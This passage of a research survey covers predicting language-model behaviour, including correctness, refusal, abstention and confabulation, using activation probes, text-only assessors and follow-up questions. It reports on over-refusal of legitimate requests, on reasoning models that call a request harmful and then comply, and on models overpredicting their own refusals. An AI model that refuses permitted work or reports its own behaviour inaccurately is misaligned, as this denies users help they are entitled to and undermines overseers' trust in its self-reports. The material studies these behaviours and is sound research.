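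Jo studied such a preference with a single question, in which someone who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, driving in 10, and neither clearly in the other six. Jo read its hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations. The oracle's answers depended on how the question was worded. Even from the tokens that expressed the recommendation to walk, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive", and in only 2 of 16 when asked openly which answer the model would give.

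Jo also examined six of the runs that ended in "drive". Just before the model gave its recommendation, the oracle still answered "walk" for five of them, although its usual answer for unrelated prompts was "drive". The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the model starting with a strong default and occasionally overriding it late in its reasoning. Always predicting "walk" would have been right in 92% of all the runs, but wrong in every run where the model answered correctly.

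## Forecasting whether the model will refuse or abstain

Refusals should be easier to forecast than correctness, because refusal depends on the model's own processing, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. But labeling a response as a refusal is harder than it seems.

A model may decline because its policy forbids the request or because it can't answer, and both kinds of reply often start with the same words. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the first token of their replies. Requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence attached, produced probabilities close to those for harmful requests. So did a request for a Black Forest cake recipe when the system prompt prohibited one. A predictor that relies on the start of the reply may therefore forecast that a model will decline, but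 not why. The reason matters because a system could send a question to a stronger model if the first one can't answer it, but shouldn't do so if the request breaks a policy.

Many replies are partial refusals, which decline one thing and offer another. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), counting these as compliance instead of refusal changed the measured accuracy of forecasts by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) labelled a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The list missed replies that hedged, left out the harmful part or refused in other words, so correct forecasts of these replies would be marked wrong.

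### Signals available before the first word

The cheapest signal is the probability that the reply will open like a refusal. With $V$ as a set of typical opening tokens, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", it is

$$P_{\text{open}} = \sum_{v \in V} p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for token $v$. The model computes these probabilities from the last prompt token anyway, so there is nothing to train.

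*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tested whether the probability of the phrase "I can't" in Llama 3.2 3B predicts refusal, using labels for the model's full replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, and its probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. This result is modest, because the model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, so a predictor that used only whether a prompt was harmful would have had an AUROC of about 0.85 on the full set.

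Kainan and Zychlinski compared chats by the probabilities of all possible first tokens and gave each chat the most common label among the three most similar chats. For refusals, the F1 score was at least 0.987 in all seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which they had only the 20 most likely tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of forecast refusals that are real) and recall (the share of real refusals that the predictor forecasts).

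However, they labelled the chats by the source of their prompts, not by the models' replies. Harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test set, counted as refusals, and ordinary instructions counted as chat. The scores therefore show how well the first token separates two very different kinds of prompt. Many harmful prompts appeared twice, once alone and once at the end of a longer chat, so near-copies could be in both the training and test data.

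Another signal is the hidden state's projection onto a "refusal direction", the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can build this difference-of-means probe without generating any replies, because its labels describe the requests. Building it this way does not show whether it forecasts refusals.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested the direction on social-media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. People who write such posts are usually seeking support, not asking for anything harmful, so a refusal can itself be a safety failure. The researchers built the direction from general requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and read the last prompt token at a middle layer. In six open-weight models, the direction separated new harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC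 of 0.97 to 1.00. In predicting refusals of the disclosures, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the dataset. These two models refused most often, and Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts.

Without a text baseline, it's hard to tell how much of this comes from the posts' wording. More explicit posts may both resemble harmful requests and draw more refusals. But when Goel and colleagues kept the posts the same and added to the prompt a response protocol developed with clinicians, projections and refusals fell in both models. The projection therefore depends on more than the post, though the added instructions could have changed the hidden state in other ways too.

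The option that takes more compute is to run the model on many prompts and train a probe on what it did. Ashok and May did this for both abstention and refusal, using the same deferral rule as for multiple-choice answers. For abstention, the prompt told the model to discuss the question, then answer it or decline if it seemed unanswerable. For refusal, the prompt told the model to turn down malicious requests.

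| Dataset | Behaviour | Coverage | Consistency with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnownUnknown | Abstention | about 15% | over 90% |
| SelfAware | Abstention | about 44% | over 90% |
| WildJailbreak | Refusal | about 83% | over 90% |

The 90% is the deferral rule's target, so coverage is more informative. On KnownUnknown, the model would still have to run on about 85% of the questions. Coverage may have been higher for refusal because the dataset mixes malicious and benign requests, which are often easy to tell apart. The same method made a prediction in only about 4% of cases when forecasting whether an answer would be low-confidence.

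Like accuracy, consistency can also be high simply because one outcome is much more common than the other.

### Borderline requests

A refusal forecast is most useful for borderline requests, where the chat model's response is hard to guess. But many probes are trained on obvious cases, such as requests for help with a bombing or a cake. In such training data, harmful intent, alarming words and refusal nearly always occur together, so a probe can score well by detecting any of them.

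*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that read the last layer's activations at the last prompt token. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy on data like their training set, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. On harmful prompts from other test sets, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

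A badly placed cut-off could explain only part of such a fall. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B did worse than chance at its cut-off, flagging 5.4% of the prompts in a new harmless set but only 0.5% in a new harmful set.

The researchers also made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but mostly classified them correctly once the researchers rephrased them. Alarming words also caused false alarms, at rates of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

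Llama 3.2 3B answered 37.3% of harmful prompts, so even a perfect detector of harm would not perfectly predict its refusals. Habibi and colleagues tried to predict which harmful prompts this model would refuse, using 75 features of its hidden states chosen because they differed between harmful and harmless prompts. With equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of features may have limited accuracy, and so may the training target, which was the probability of "I can't" rather than actual refusals.

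Where the probe reads also matters. Mishra and colleagues compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, in 15 models. To find out whether a score follows a particular model's refusals or only the content of the prompt, they took pairs of models, A and B, and kept the prompts that exactly one of them refused. On these prompts, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals, and $\pi_{BA}$ the AUROC of B's score for B's. Their statistic is

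$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

A text classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model will answer it. Model B refused exactly the prompts that model A answered, so if the classifier ranks A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it must rank B's with 0.3, and $\Pi$ is zero. Only information specific to each model can raise $\Pi$.

Scores from the end of the template tracked the individual model's refusals, while scores from the end of the request were largely independent of them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) similarly finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS are almost at right angles (cosine 0.16). Refusal forecasts should therefore use scores from the end of the template.

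The summed probability of eight refusal openers had a $\Pi$ of 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another, which corresponds to an average AUROC of about 0.73 and 0.75 on the prompts on which the models differ. These AUROCs are much lower than those for clear-cut prompts, but they are evidence of a signal that could not come from a score based only on the text, which would be the same for both models. Noise in the refusal labels probably also lowers these figures.

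Refusals of harmless requests are a further problem because they may not share one direction in activation space. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on text that sounded dangerous. The average direction from answered to wrongly refused requests varied with the task and had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

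By a rough calculation, if activations vary equally in all directions and the best direction for predicting wrongful refusals has an AUROC of 0.90, a direction with a cosine of 0.41 to it would have an AUROC of 0.70. Training a separate direction for each kind of task, using requests the model itself refused or answered, should do better but requires many more labelled replies.

### Asking the model whether it will refuse

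A user can also ask the model to predict whether it will refuse a request. This black-box method doesn't require access to activations, so it works even when the weights are closed. Gondil wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. Gondil asked a model to predict whether it would refuse a request and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave it the same request in a new context that didn't include the prediction.

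Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. The errors were concentrated at two of the five levels, as the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 show:

| Harm level | Requests, with paraphrases | Refused | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, borderline | 300 | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| 4, likely harmful | 150 | 57% | 20.7% |
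| 1, 2 and 5 together | 450 | nearly all of level 5, almost none of 1 and 2 | about 1% |

The model answered nearly everything in the level called borderline. Always forecasting an answer there would have been wrong only 0.3% of the time, far less often than the model's own predictions were. At level 4, where its behaviour varied, its predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for always forecasting a refusal. Over all five levels, this gain and loss cancel out, and the model did about as well as a rule that forecast refusal at levels 4 and 5 and an answer everywhere else. Both were right about 93% of the time.

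Of Sonnet 4's 63 errors, 60 were forecasts of refusals that didn't happen. Llama 3.1 405B overpredicted refusals even more. On requests that it almost always answered, its forecasts were right only 69% of the time.

Gondil also grouped requests by how often the model refused them across the different wordings. Accuracy was between 56% and 79% for requests with mixed outcomes, against 94% or more for consistent ones in the Claude and GPT models. This gap is partly unavoidable. The model refused each mixed request in one or two of its three wordings, so a predictor that makes the same forecast for all three can be right on at most two, or 67%. GPT-5.2's 66% and 69% are about at that limit, and the Claude models' 75% to 79% exceed it, so their predictions must have reflected some of the effects of wording.

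The use of three wordings also undermines Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely ambivalent, which is based on how few requests had refusal rates between 40% and 60%. With three replies per request, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so hardly any request could have fallen in that range.

For some models, confidence was a useful sign of whether a prediction was right. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama's most confident predictions were right 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions overall.

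### Reasoning that may end in compliance

A reasoning model may write that a request is illegal and that it should not help, then help anyway. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their developers had fine-tuned them on written reasoning, mostly about mathematics and science, without further safety training, and the models often complied with harmful requests.

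The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model reply from there, and used an automated judge to label the reply as safe or unsafe. Their linear probe read the last layer at the end of the latest sentence. The text monitors read the request and the reasoning. They included GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller language model fine-tuned on the same task, and classifiers built to recognise harmful text. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, the results were as follows, with safe replies as the class to detect and PR-AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve:

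| Model | F1, guessing | F1, best text monitor | F1, probe | PR-AUC, best text monitor | PR-AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The probe had the best F1 for all five models, but it clearly led in PR-AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, for only two. For the Llama model, a text classifier ranked the cases better. Part of the probe's F1 advantage probably comes from a well-placed cut-off, because the probe learned from labelled replies, whereas the harmful-text classifiers kept cut-offs meant for a different task.

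Seven graduate students in computer science also tried the task on 60 examples. Those who had seen no labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.57, and those who had been given 100 reached 0.52. Their accuracy was 76% to 78%, but always forecasting compliance would have come close to that, because up to 75% of the replies in these datasets were unsafe. Some students relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", and found neither reliable. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe when both had the same 100 examples.

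Most of these forecasts came after the model had begun to reason. For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The prompt's hidden state therefore carried some information about the final reply, but much less than later states did. Chan and colleagues found that reliable forecasts required about half of the reasoning. Refusals may be determined earlier in models with more safety training, but this experiment could not test that.

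### Abstaining or making up an answer

When a model lacks a fact, it can abstain or confabulate, that is, confidently give a wrong answer. Kazei tested whether a probe could predict which it will do from the hidden state before the first token. Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 147 of the 784 factual questions and answered 402 wrongly. On these 549 questions, the probe separated abstentions from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. Its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points above the best of the four text baselines, compared with a margin of only 2.4 points for predicting correctness on all questions.

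All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. A probe could have relied on this pattern, but when Kazei kept only the questions about later events, the probe's margin over the text baseline grew to 9.6 points.

The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is too small to distinguish from variation between data splits. Llama abstained on 97.5% of the later-event questions it didn't answer correctly, so the date in the question was enough to predict most of its abstentions. On two other sets of factual questions, a probe for Llama's abstentions beat the text baselines by 18 to 25 points. A probe therefore adds more when it is harder to tell from the question whether the model will abstain.

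In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe mostly detected the first word the model was about to write. Abstentions almost always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promoted most were all forms of "as". The probe learned from examples the opening word that someone would have to list by hand for the opening-words method.

A reply that opens like an abstention doesn't always end as one. Kazei pushed the hidden state along this direction on questions that the model had answered wrongly. At the strongest push, every reply opened like an abstention, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest gave an answer. Writing the opening words into the reply, without changing the hidden state, had about the same effect. The opening is a good predictor when the model produces it without intervention, but it doesn't by itself cause the model to abstain.

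How abstention works may also differ between models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining was the default and familiar names suppressed it. Kazei's results suggest that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and abstains when something in the question, such as a recent date, triggers it. Kazei did not test whether abstention and policy refusals share a direction, so a probe trained on one may not forecast the other.

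## How activation probes compare with predictors that see only text

Many users can't read a model's hidden states, but anyone who writes a prompt can analyse its text. The value of a probe therefore depends on how well a predictor can do from text alone.

### What access can add

In principle, hidden states add nothing to the prompt. A model's weights are fixed, so the prompt $x$ determines the hidden state $h$, and $h$ can't contain information about the outcome $Y$ that $x$ lacks:

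$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With unlimited training data and computing power, a predictor that sees only the prompt could match any probe.

Hidden states are useful because information about a model's answers is easier to extract from them than from text. Suppose a model correctly names the country for 500 of 1,000 small towns, and the towns' names give no clue about which 500. A text classifier trained on half of the towns can only guess whether the model will be right about the rest. But if one direction in the hidden states reflects how familiar a name is to the model, a probe trained on a few dozen towns could predict the model's correctness on the others. To match the probe, a text-only predictor would need information about how often each town appears in the model's training data,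 or would have to repeat the model's computation.

Probes lose their advantage over text-only predictors when the difficulty is visible in the text. If a model fails at multiplication whenever the numbers have more than four digits, counting digits is enough to predict its failures. Probes should therefore help most when success depends on what a particular model has memorised rather than on the problem itself.

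The comparison also depends on which text-only predictor is used. For a question about a small town, a word count includes no outside knowledge of the town, but another language model, trained on much of the same text as the first, may have similar gaps in its knowledge, which could help it predict the first model's errors.

### Predictors that read only the question

The simplest text predictors use the prompt's length or word counts, together with a record of which earlier prompts the model got right. On programming tasks, a predictor using word counts did nearly as well as Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for two models and better than it for a third.

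An assessor can instead use a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the question. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained assessors to predict the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers, from counts of short word sequences to an OpenAI embedding, with three classifiers, which made 492 pairs of model and assessor. Most AUROCs were close to 0.5, and only a few were near 0.7. None of the four text representations was consistently best, and small language models fine-tuned as assessors were not competitive.

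The benchmark also measures the share of questions a user could accept while keeping the model's error rate below a chosen limit. For the best pairs, this share was fairly large at a limit of 20% but dropped sharply at 10%. A 20% limit is not a demanding target for a model that is already right 75% of the time. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which the assessors had not trained, the shares were lower and different pairs did best. The rules allow assessors to use a model's activations but not its outputs. None of the baseline assessors used activations, so these results can't show how much a probe would have added.

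The same OpenAI embedding did better on trivia questions, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used it with logistic regression and got AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85. Part of the difference may come from the multiple-choice format of MMLU-Pro, in which lucky guesses count as successes.

Assessors usually need each new model's results on many questions. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) reduced this to 100 reference questions. Their assessor's inputs are which of these questions the model got right and either the new question's embedding or its similarity to the reference questions. They trained it on results from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and its predecessors, and applied it to newer ones, such as four versions of GPT-4. On questions like those in training, it did nearly as well as assessors trained separately for each new model on the whole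 training set, which had about 21,000 questions in the larger of two collections. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

All of these assessors did worse when the test questions came from other datasets, and even those trained for a single model sometimes did poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on new kinds of question, but acknowledge that better features might help. The results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues support the idea that better features help, at least for simple tasks. Their logistic-regression text assessor, trained on trivia, had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.53 on arithmetic, but the probe did well there, which shows that the models' failures were predictable.

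A language model fine-tuned on records of which questions other models answered correctly is a stronger text-only predictor. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to predict whether other models' answers were correct. One version was trained on a single model's results on about 10,000 MMLU questions, and another on the pooled results of eight models. Given only the question, the pooled version was about two percentage points more accurate with the same total amount of training. Models apparently tend to get the same questions wrong, so one model's results help predict another's.

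Adding the model's chosen answer raised accuracy by a further seven points for the pooled version and four for the single-model version. Removing the answering model's name from the pooled version's training prompts then lowered its accuracy only from 78.9% to 76.3%, so general knowledge of the subject accounted for most of its performance. Results were best when the predictors read the full response, with AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B of 0.890 for the pooled version and 0.857 for the single-model version. These figures measure how well the predictors check a finished response, so they aren't comparable with those of a probe that forecasts correctness before generation.

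### Predictors that question the model

Asking a model how likely it is to answer correctly requires no training data, but most models' replies predict correctness poorly. On trivia, the percentages given by the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, well below the probe's.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, developed a method called QueRE that asks about 50 yes-or-no questions. Some concern the answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and others don't, such as "Can you create images?" For each follow-up question $q_j$, they record

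$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

where $x$ is the original question and $a$ the model's answer. A linear classifier then predicts from these probabilities whether the answer is correct. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a user can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

Sam and colleagues compared QueRE with a linear probe on three Llama 3 models. The AUROCs, for the models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in that order, were:

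| Dataset | Follow-up questions | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (free answers) | 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.66, 0.65, 0.71 |
| SQuAD (free answers) | 0.96, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up content) | 0.75, 0.68, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.60 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.70, 0.84, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.79, 0.87 |
| WinoGrande (common sense, two options) | 0.54, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.55 |
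| CommonsenseQA (common sense, five options) | 0.72, 0.83, 0.96 | 0.84, 0.89, 0.95 |
| DHate (recognising hate speech) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.98, 1.00 |

QueRE did far better on the two datasets with free-form answers. The hidden state did clearly better on hate speech for all three models, and on CommonsenseQA for the two smaller ones. The perfect score on hate speech is suspicious, because that dataset's examples were written to fool classifiers. Some property of the prompts may have revealed which ones the model would get wrong.

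QueRE asks nearly all its questions after the model has answered, so it is mostly a way to check answers. The exception is "Will you answer this question correctly?", which it asks beforehand. The probability of "yes" to that question alone had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.56 on Natural Questions and SQuAD, compared with 0.78 to 0.92 for "Do you think your answer is correct?", asked after the answer. A large part of QueRE's advantage over earlier signals therefore depends on the model having already answered.

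The answer's form may also matter. On SQuAD, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model can be marked wrong for writing a full sentence instead of a name. Questions asked after the model answers could detect that difference, but a probe on the prompt would have to predict it before the answer is written.

The probe in this comparison was probably weaker than it could have been. Sam and colleagues used their software's default penalty for logistic regression and only 1,000 training examples for the largest model. That model's hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so the probe had about eight times as many weights as examples, while QueRE had about 50 features. Using validation data to choose a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

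The very high scores also didn't extend to the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. QueRE's AUROC was 0.68 for both models on Natural Questions, and 0.69 and 0.71 respectively on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, measuring how much the meaning varied across repeated answers scored slightly higher.

QueRE has a practical advantage over a probe because its features have the same meaning in every model. A classifier trained on the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.84 on the 8-billion-parameter one. A probe can't transfer directly between these models because their hidden states differ in length.

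When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest, the probabilities of "yes" still helped to predict correctness, though less well. The method therefore doesn't depend on the model understanding itself. Each probability is a function of the model's activations, so a user who sees only outputs can combine many probabilities to get some of the information in those activations indirectly.

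### The case against privileged knowledge

When a probe beats a text predictor, the hidden states may contain information about the model's own abilities, or they may just represent the question better than the text predictor does. Researchers call the first possibility privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that an outside reader can't get from the question.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that much of the reported accuracy of probes comes from information in the question. They describe three shortcuts. First, a model may be better at one subject than another, so recognising the subject is enough to predict many outcomes. Second, questions with two options are easier to guess. Third, some questions have several right answers but the dataset lists only one, such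 as physics for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so correct answers on certain topics regularly count as wrong.

To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on embeddings from sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to predict the correctness of Llama 3 8B. They compared it with a small neural network that read Llama's own hidden state. They then removed questions with two options, or tested on subjects that were absent from training:

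| Dataset | Text encoder | Llama's hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

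On ParaRel, a tiny text encoder nearly matched the probe until the subjects changed, so an AUROC of 0.888 on that dataset is weak evidence that the probe detects what the model knows. The probe still did better in every comparison, and Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the model.

That subtraction is only a rough measure, because the probe has less room to improve on a text encoder that already does well. On ParaRel, the difference rises from 0.062 to 0.128 when the subjects change, but it falls slightly as a share of the distance between the text encoder's score and a perfect score, from 35% to 30%. These figures don't support the paper's suggestion that the probe relies more on information about the model once the shortcuts are gone.

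The text encoder is also an imperfect stand-in for information about the question. Its classifier trains on Llama's record of successes, so it can learn facts about the model, such as that Llama is good at science. It also probably misses some information about the question, because such a small encoder probably can't distinguish obscure people or places from well-known ones. A larger encoder might, and that would remove part of the difference that Seo and colleagues attribute to the model.

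A much simpler method tells the model to answer in one word and uses the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, without training on the full hidden state. Its AUROC on ParaRel was 0.692, far below the probe's 0.888, but on new subjects it was 0.731, compared with the probe's 0.703. The first-token probabilities contain little information about the subject of a question, which may be why a change of subject affected them less.

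Xiao and colleagues argue more directly against privileged knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. The two models also predicted Qwen's results about equally well. If a model had private information about its own correctness, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did.

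Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate as either predictor. Their accuracies therefore can't show which one ranked the questions better.

When both models also saw the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. A stronger outside model may therefore be more useful for checking an answer than the model that wrote it. This result provides little evidence about forecasting, where there is no answer to check.

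### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reply in *Masked by Consensus* that ordinary test sets can hide privileged knowledge. If two models usually get the same questions right, information about one model's success also helps predict the other's.

Suppose two models each answer half of 100 questions correctly, and on 80 of the questions they are either both right or both wrong. A predictor that identifies exactly which questions the first model gets right, using no information about the second, will still have an AUROC of 0.80 for the second model. It will be wrong on all of the other 20 questions. A comparison on all 100 questions would make this predictor appear to have a lot of information about the second model.

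Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of school problems). For HotpotQA, they left out the supporting documents so the models had to answer from memory. The models wrote at most 32 tokens per factual question and 2,048 per math problem.

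For each model, the researchers trained a self-probe to predict the model's correctness from its own hidden states at the end of the question. They also trained cross-model probes, which predict the same model's correctness from another model's hidden states, and a probe on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. All the probes were regularised logistic regressions, but small neural networks gave similar results. The researchers probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

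On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage. In an extended comparison that also allowed cross-model probes on Qwen3-32B, the self-probe's AUROC on factual questions differed from the best cross-model probe's by −0.012 to +0.002 for Llama and Qwen2.5. Gemma's self-probe was ahead by about 0.02, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best of the three at predicting the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better. In mathematics, no self-probe had a reliable advantage. On factual questions, self-probes were only slightly better than the embedding model, which does not answer questions and so has no correctness of its own to act as a proxy.

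Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on the questions where just one model in a pair was right. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model's success there always means the other's failure, and a cross-model probe could have learned to reverse its signal.

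On the factual questions, self-probes now beat the cross-model probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper puts the gap at about 5%. This matches the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score,

$$\frac{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{cross}}}{1 - A_{\text{cross}}}$$

and not a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. In the comparison that included Qwen3-32B, the raw differences for the three main models were between 0.015 and 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. Using the best layer instead of the average, they were between 0.030 and 0.081.

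Both kinds of probe did poorly on these questions. Calculated from the reported differences and percentages, the layer-averaged AUROCs were roughly 0.48 to 0.56 for the cross-model probes and 0.50 to 0.57 for the self-probes. Even at the best layer, the self-probes reached only about 0.53 to 0.59. A model's own hidden states therefore helped little on the questions where its correctness differed from another model's.

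The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the test puts cross-model probes at a disadvantage. Information in the other model's hidden states about whether that model will succeed is useful during training, when the models mostly agree, but misleading on the questions where they disagree. The gap is still evidence of model-specific information, because both probes would learn about the same scores if all the hidden states contained only properties of the question. But part of the gap comes from the other model's misleading information, so it overstates how much model-specific information the self-probe picks up.

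Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that questions on which models disagree are harder and that harder questions happen to favour self-probes. They reply that difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but cross-model probes were hurt more. The misleading signal would also hurt cross-model probes more, so this reply is a better argument against difficulty as the sole explanation than for a lot of private information.

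Differences between layers independently support a link with memory. On factual questions, the self-probe had no advantage in the earliest layers. An advantage appeared reliably about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and grew towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that early layers represent the question, while later ones reflect whether the model has retrieved the relevant fact.

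In mathematics, probes on a model's own activations had no advantage over cross-model probes, even on problems where the models disagreed. On MATH, the differences ranged from −0.011 to −0.004 for the three main models. On GSM1K, cross-model probes usually did better, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, so those figures are imprecise. Mathematical difficulty may depend mainly on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent. Many of the differences between models may also arise later, during their written reasoning.

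The researchers also replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on the hidden states for these sentences kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they did no better than chance, because it is hard to judge the difficulty of a calculation from words such as "savings account". Much of the signal therefore comes from the topics and names in a question, and a good text predictor can use some of these too.

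These results resolve part of the disagreement. Models have some private information about which facts they can recall, but on ordinary test sets it adds almost nothing to what another model's hidden states provide. Someone who can't read a model's activations could train a probe on an open model of similar size and expect to lose about 0.03 or less in AUROC on questions like these. They would still need a record of which questions the target model answered correctly. The probe may also fail on new subjects, because Ashuach and colleagues always trained and tested on the same dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe had its clearest advantage over a text embedding on new subjects.

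### Margins within the same experiment

Each row below shows the score of a probe on the model's own hidden states minus the score of a text-only predictor from the same experiment. A negative number means the text-only predictor did better. Scores are AUROC unless the row is labeled otherwise. The row for the fine-tuned model uses the score of a fine-tuned version of the target model in place of a probe's score.

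| Rival | Access needed | Task and target model | Margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Prompts and past results | MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.08 | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Small text encoder | Prompts and past results | ParaRel, Llama 3 8B | +0.06 (new subjects: +0.13) | Seo and colleagues |
| Large text embedding with logistic regression | Prompts and past results | Trivia, six models | −0.06 to +0.07 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
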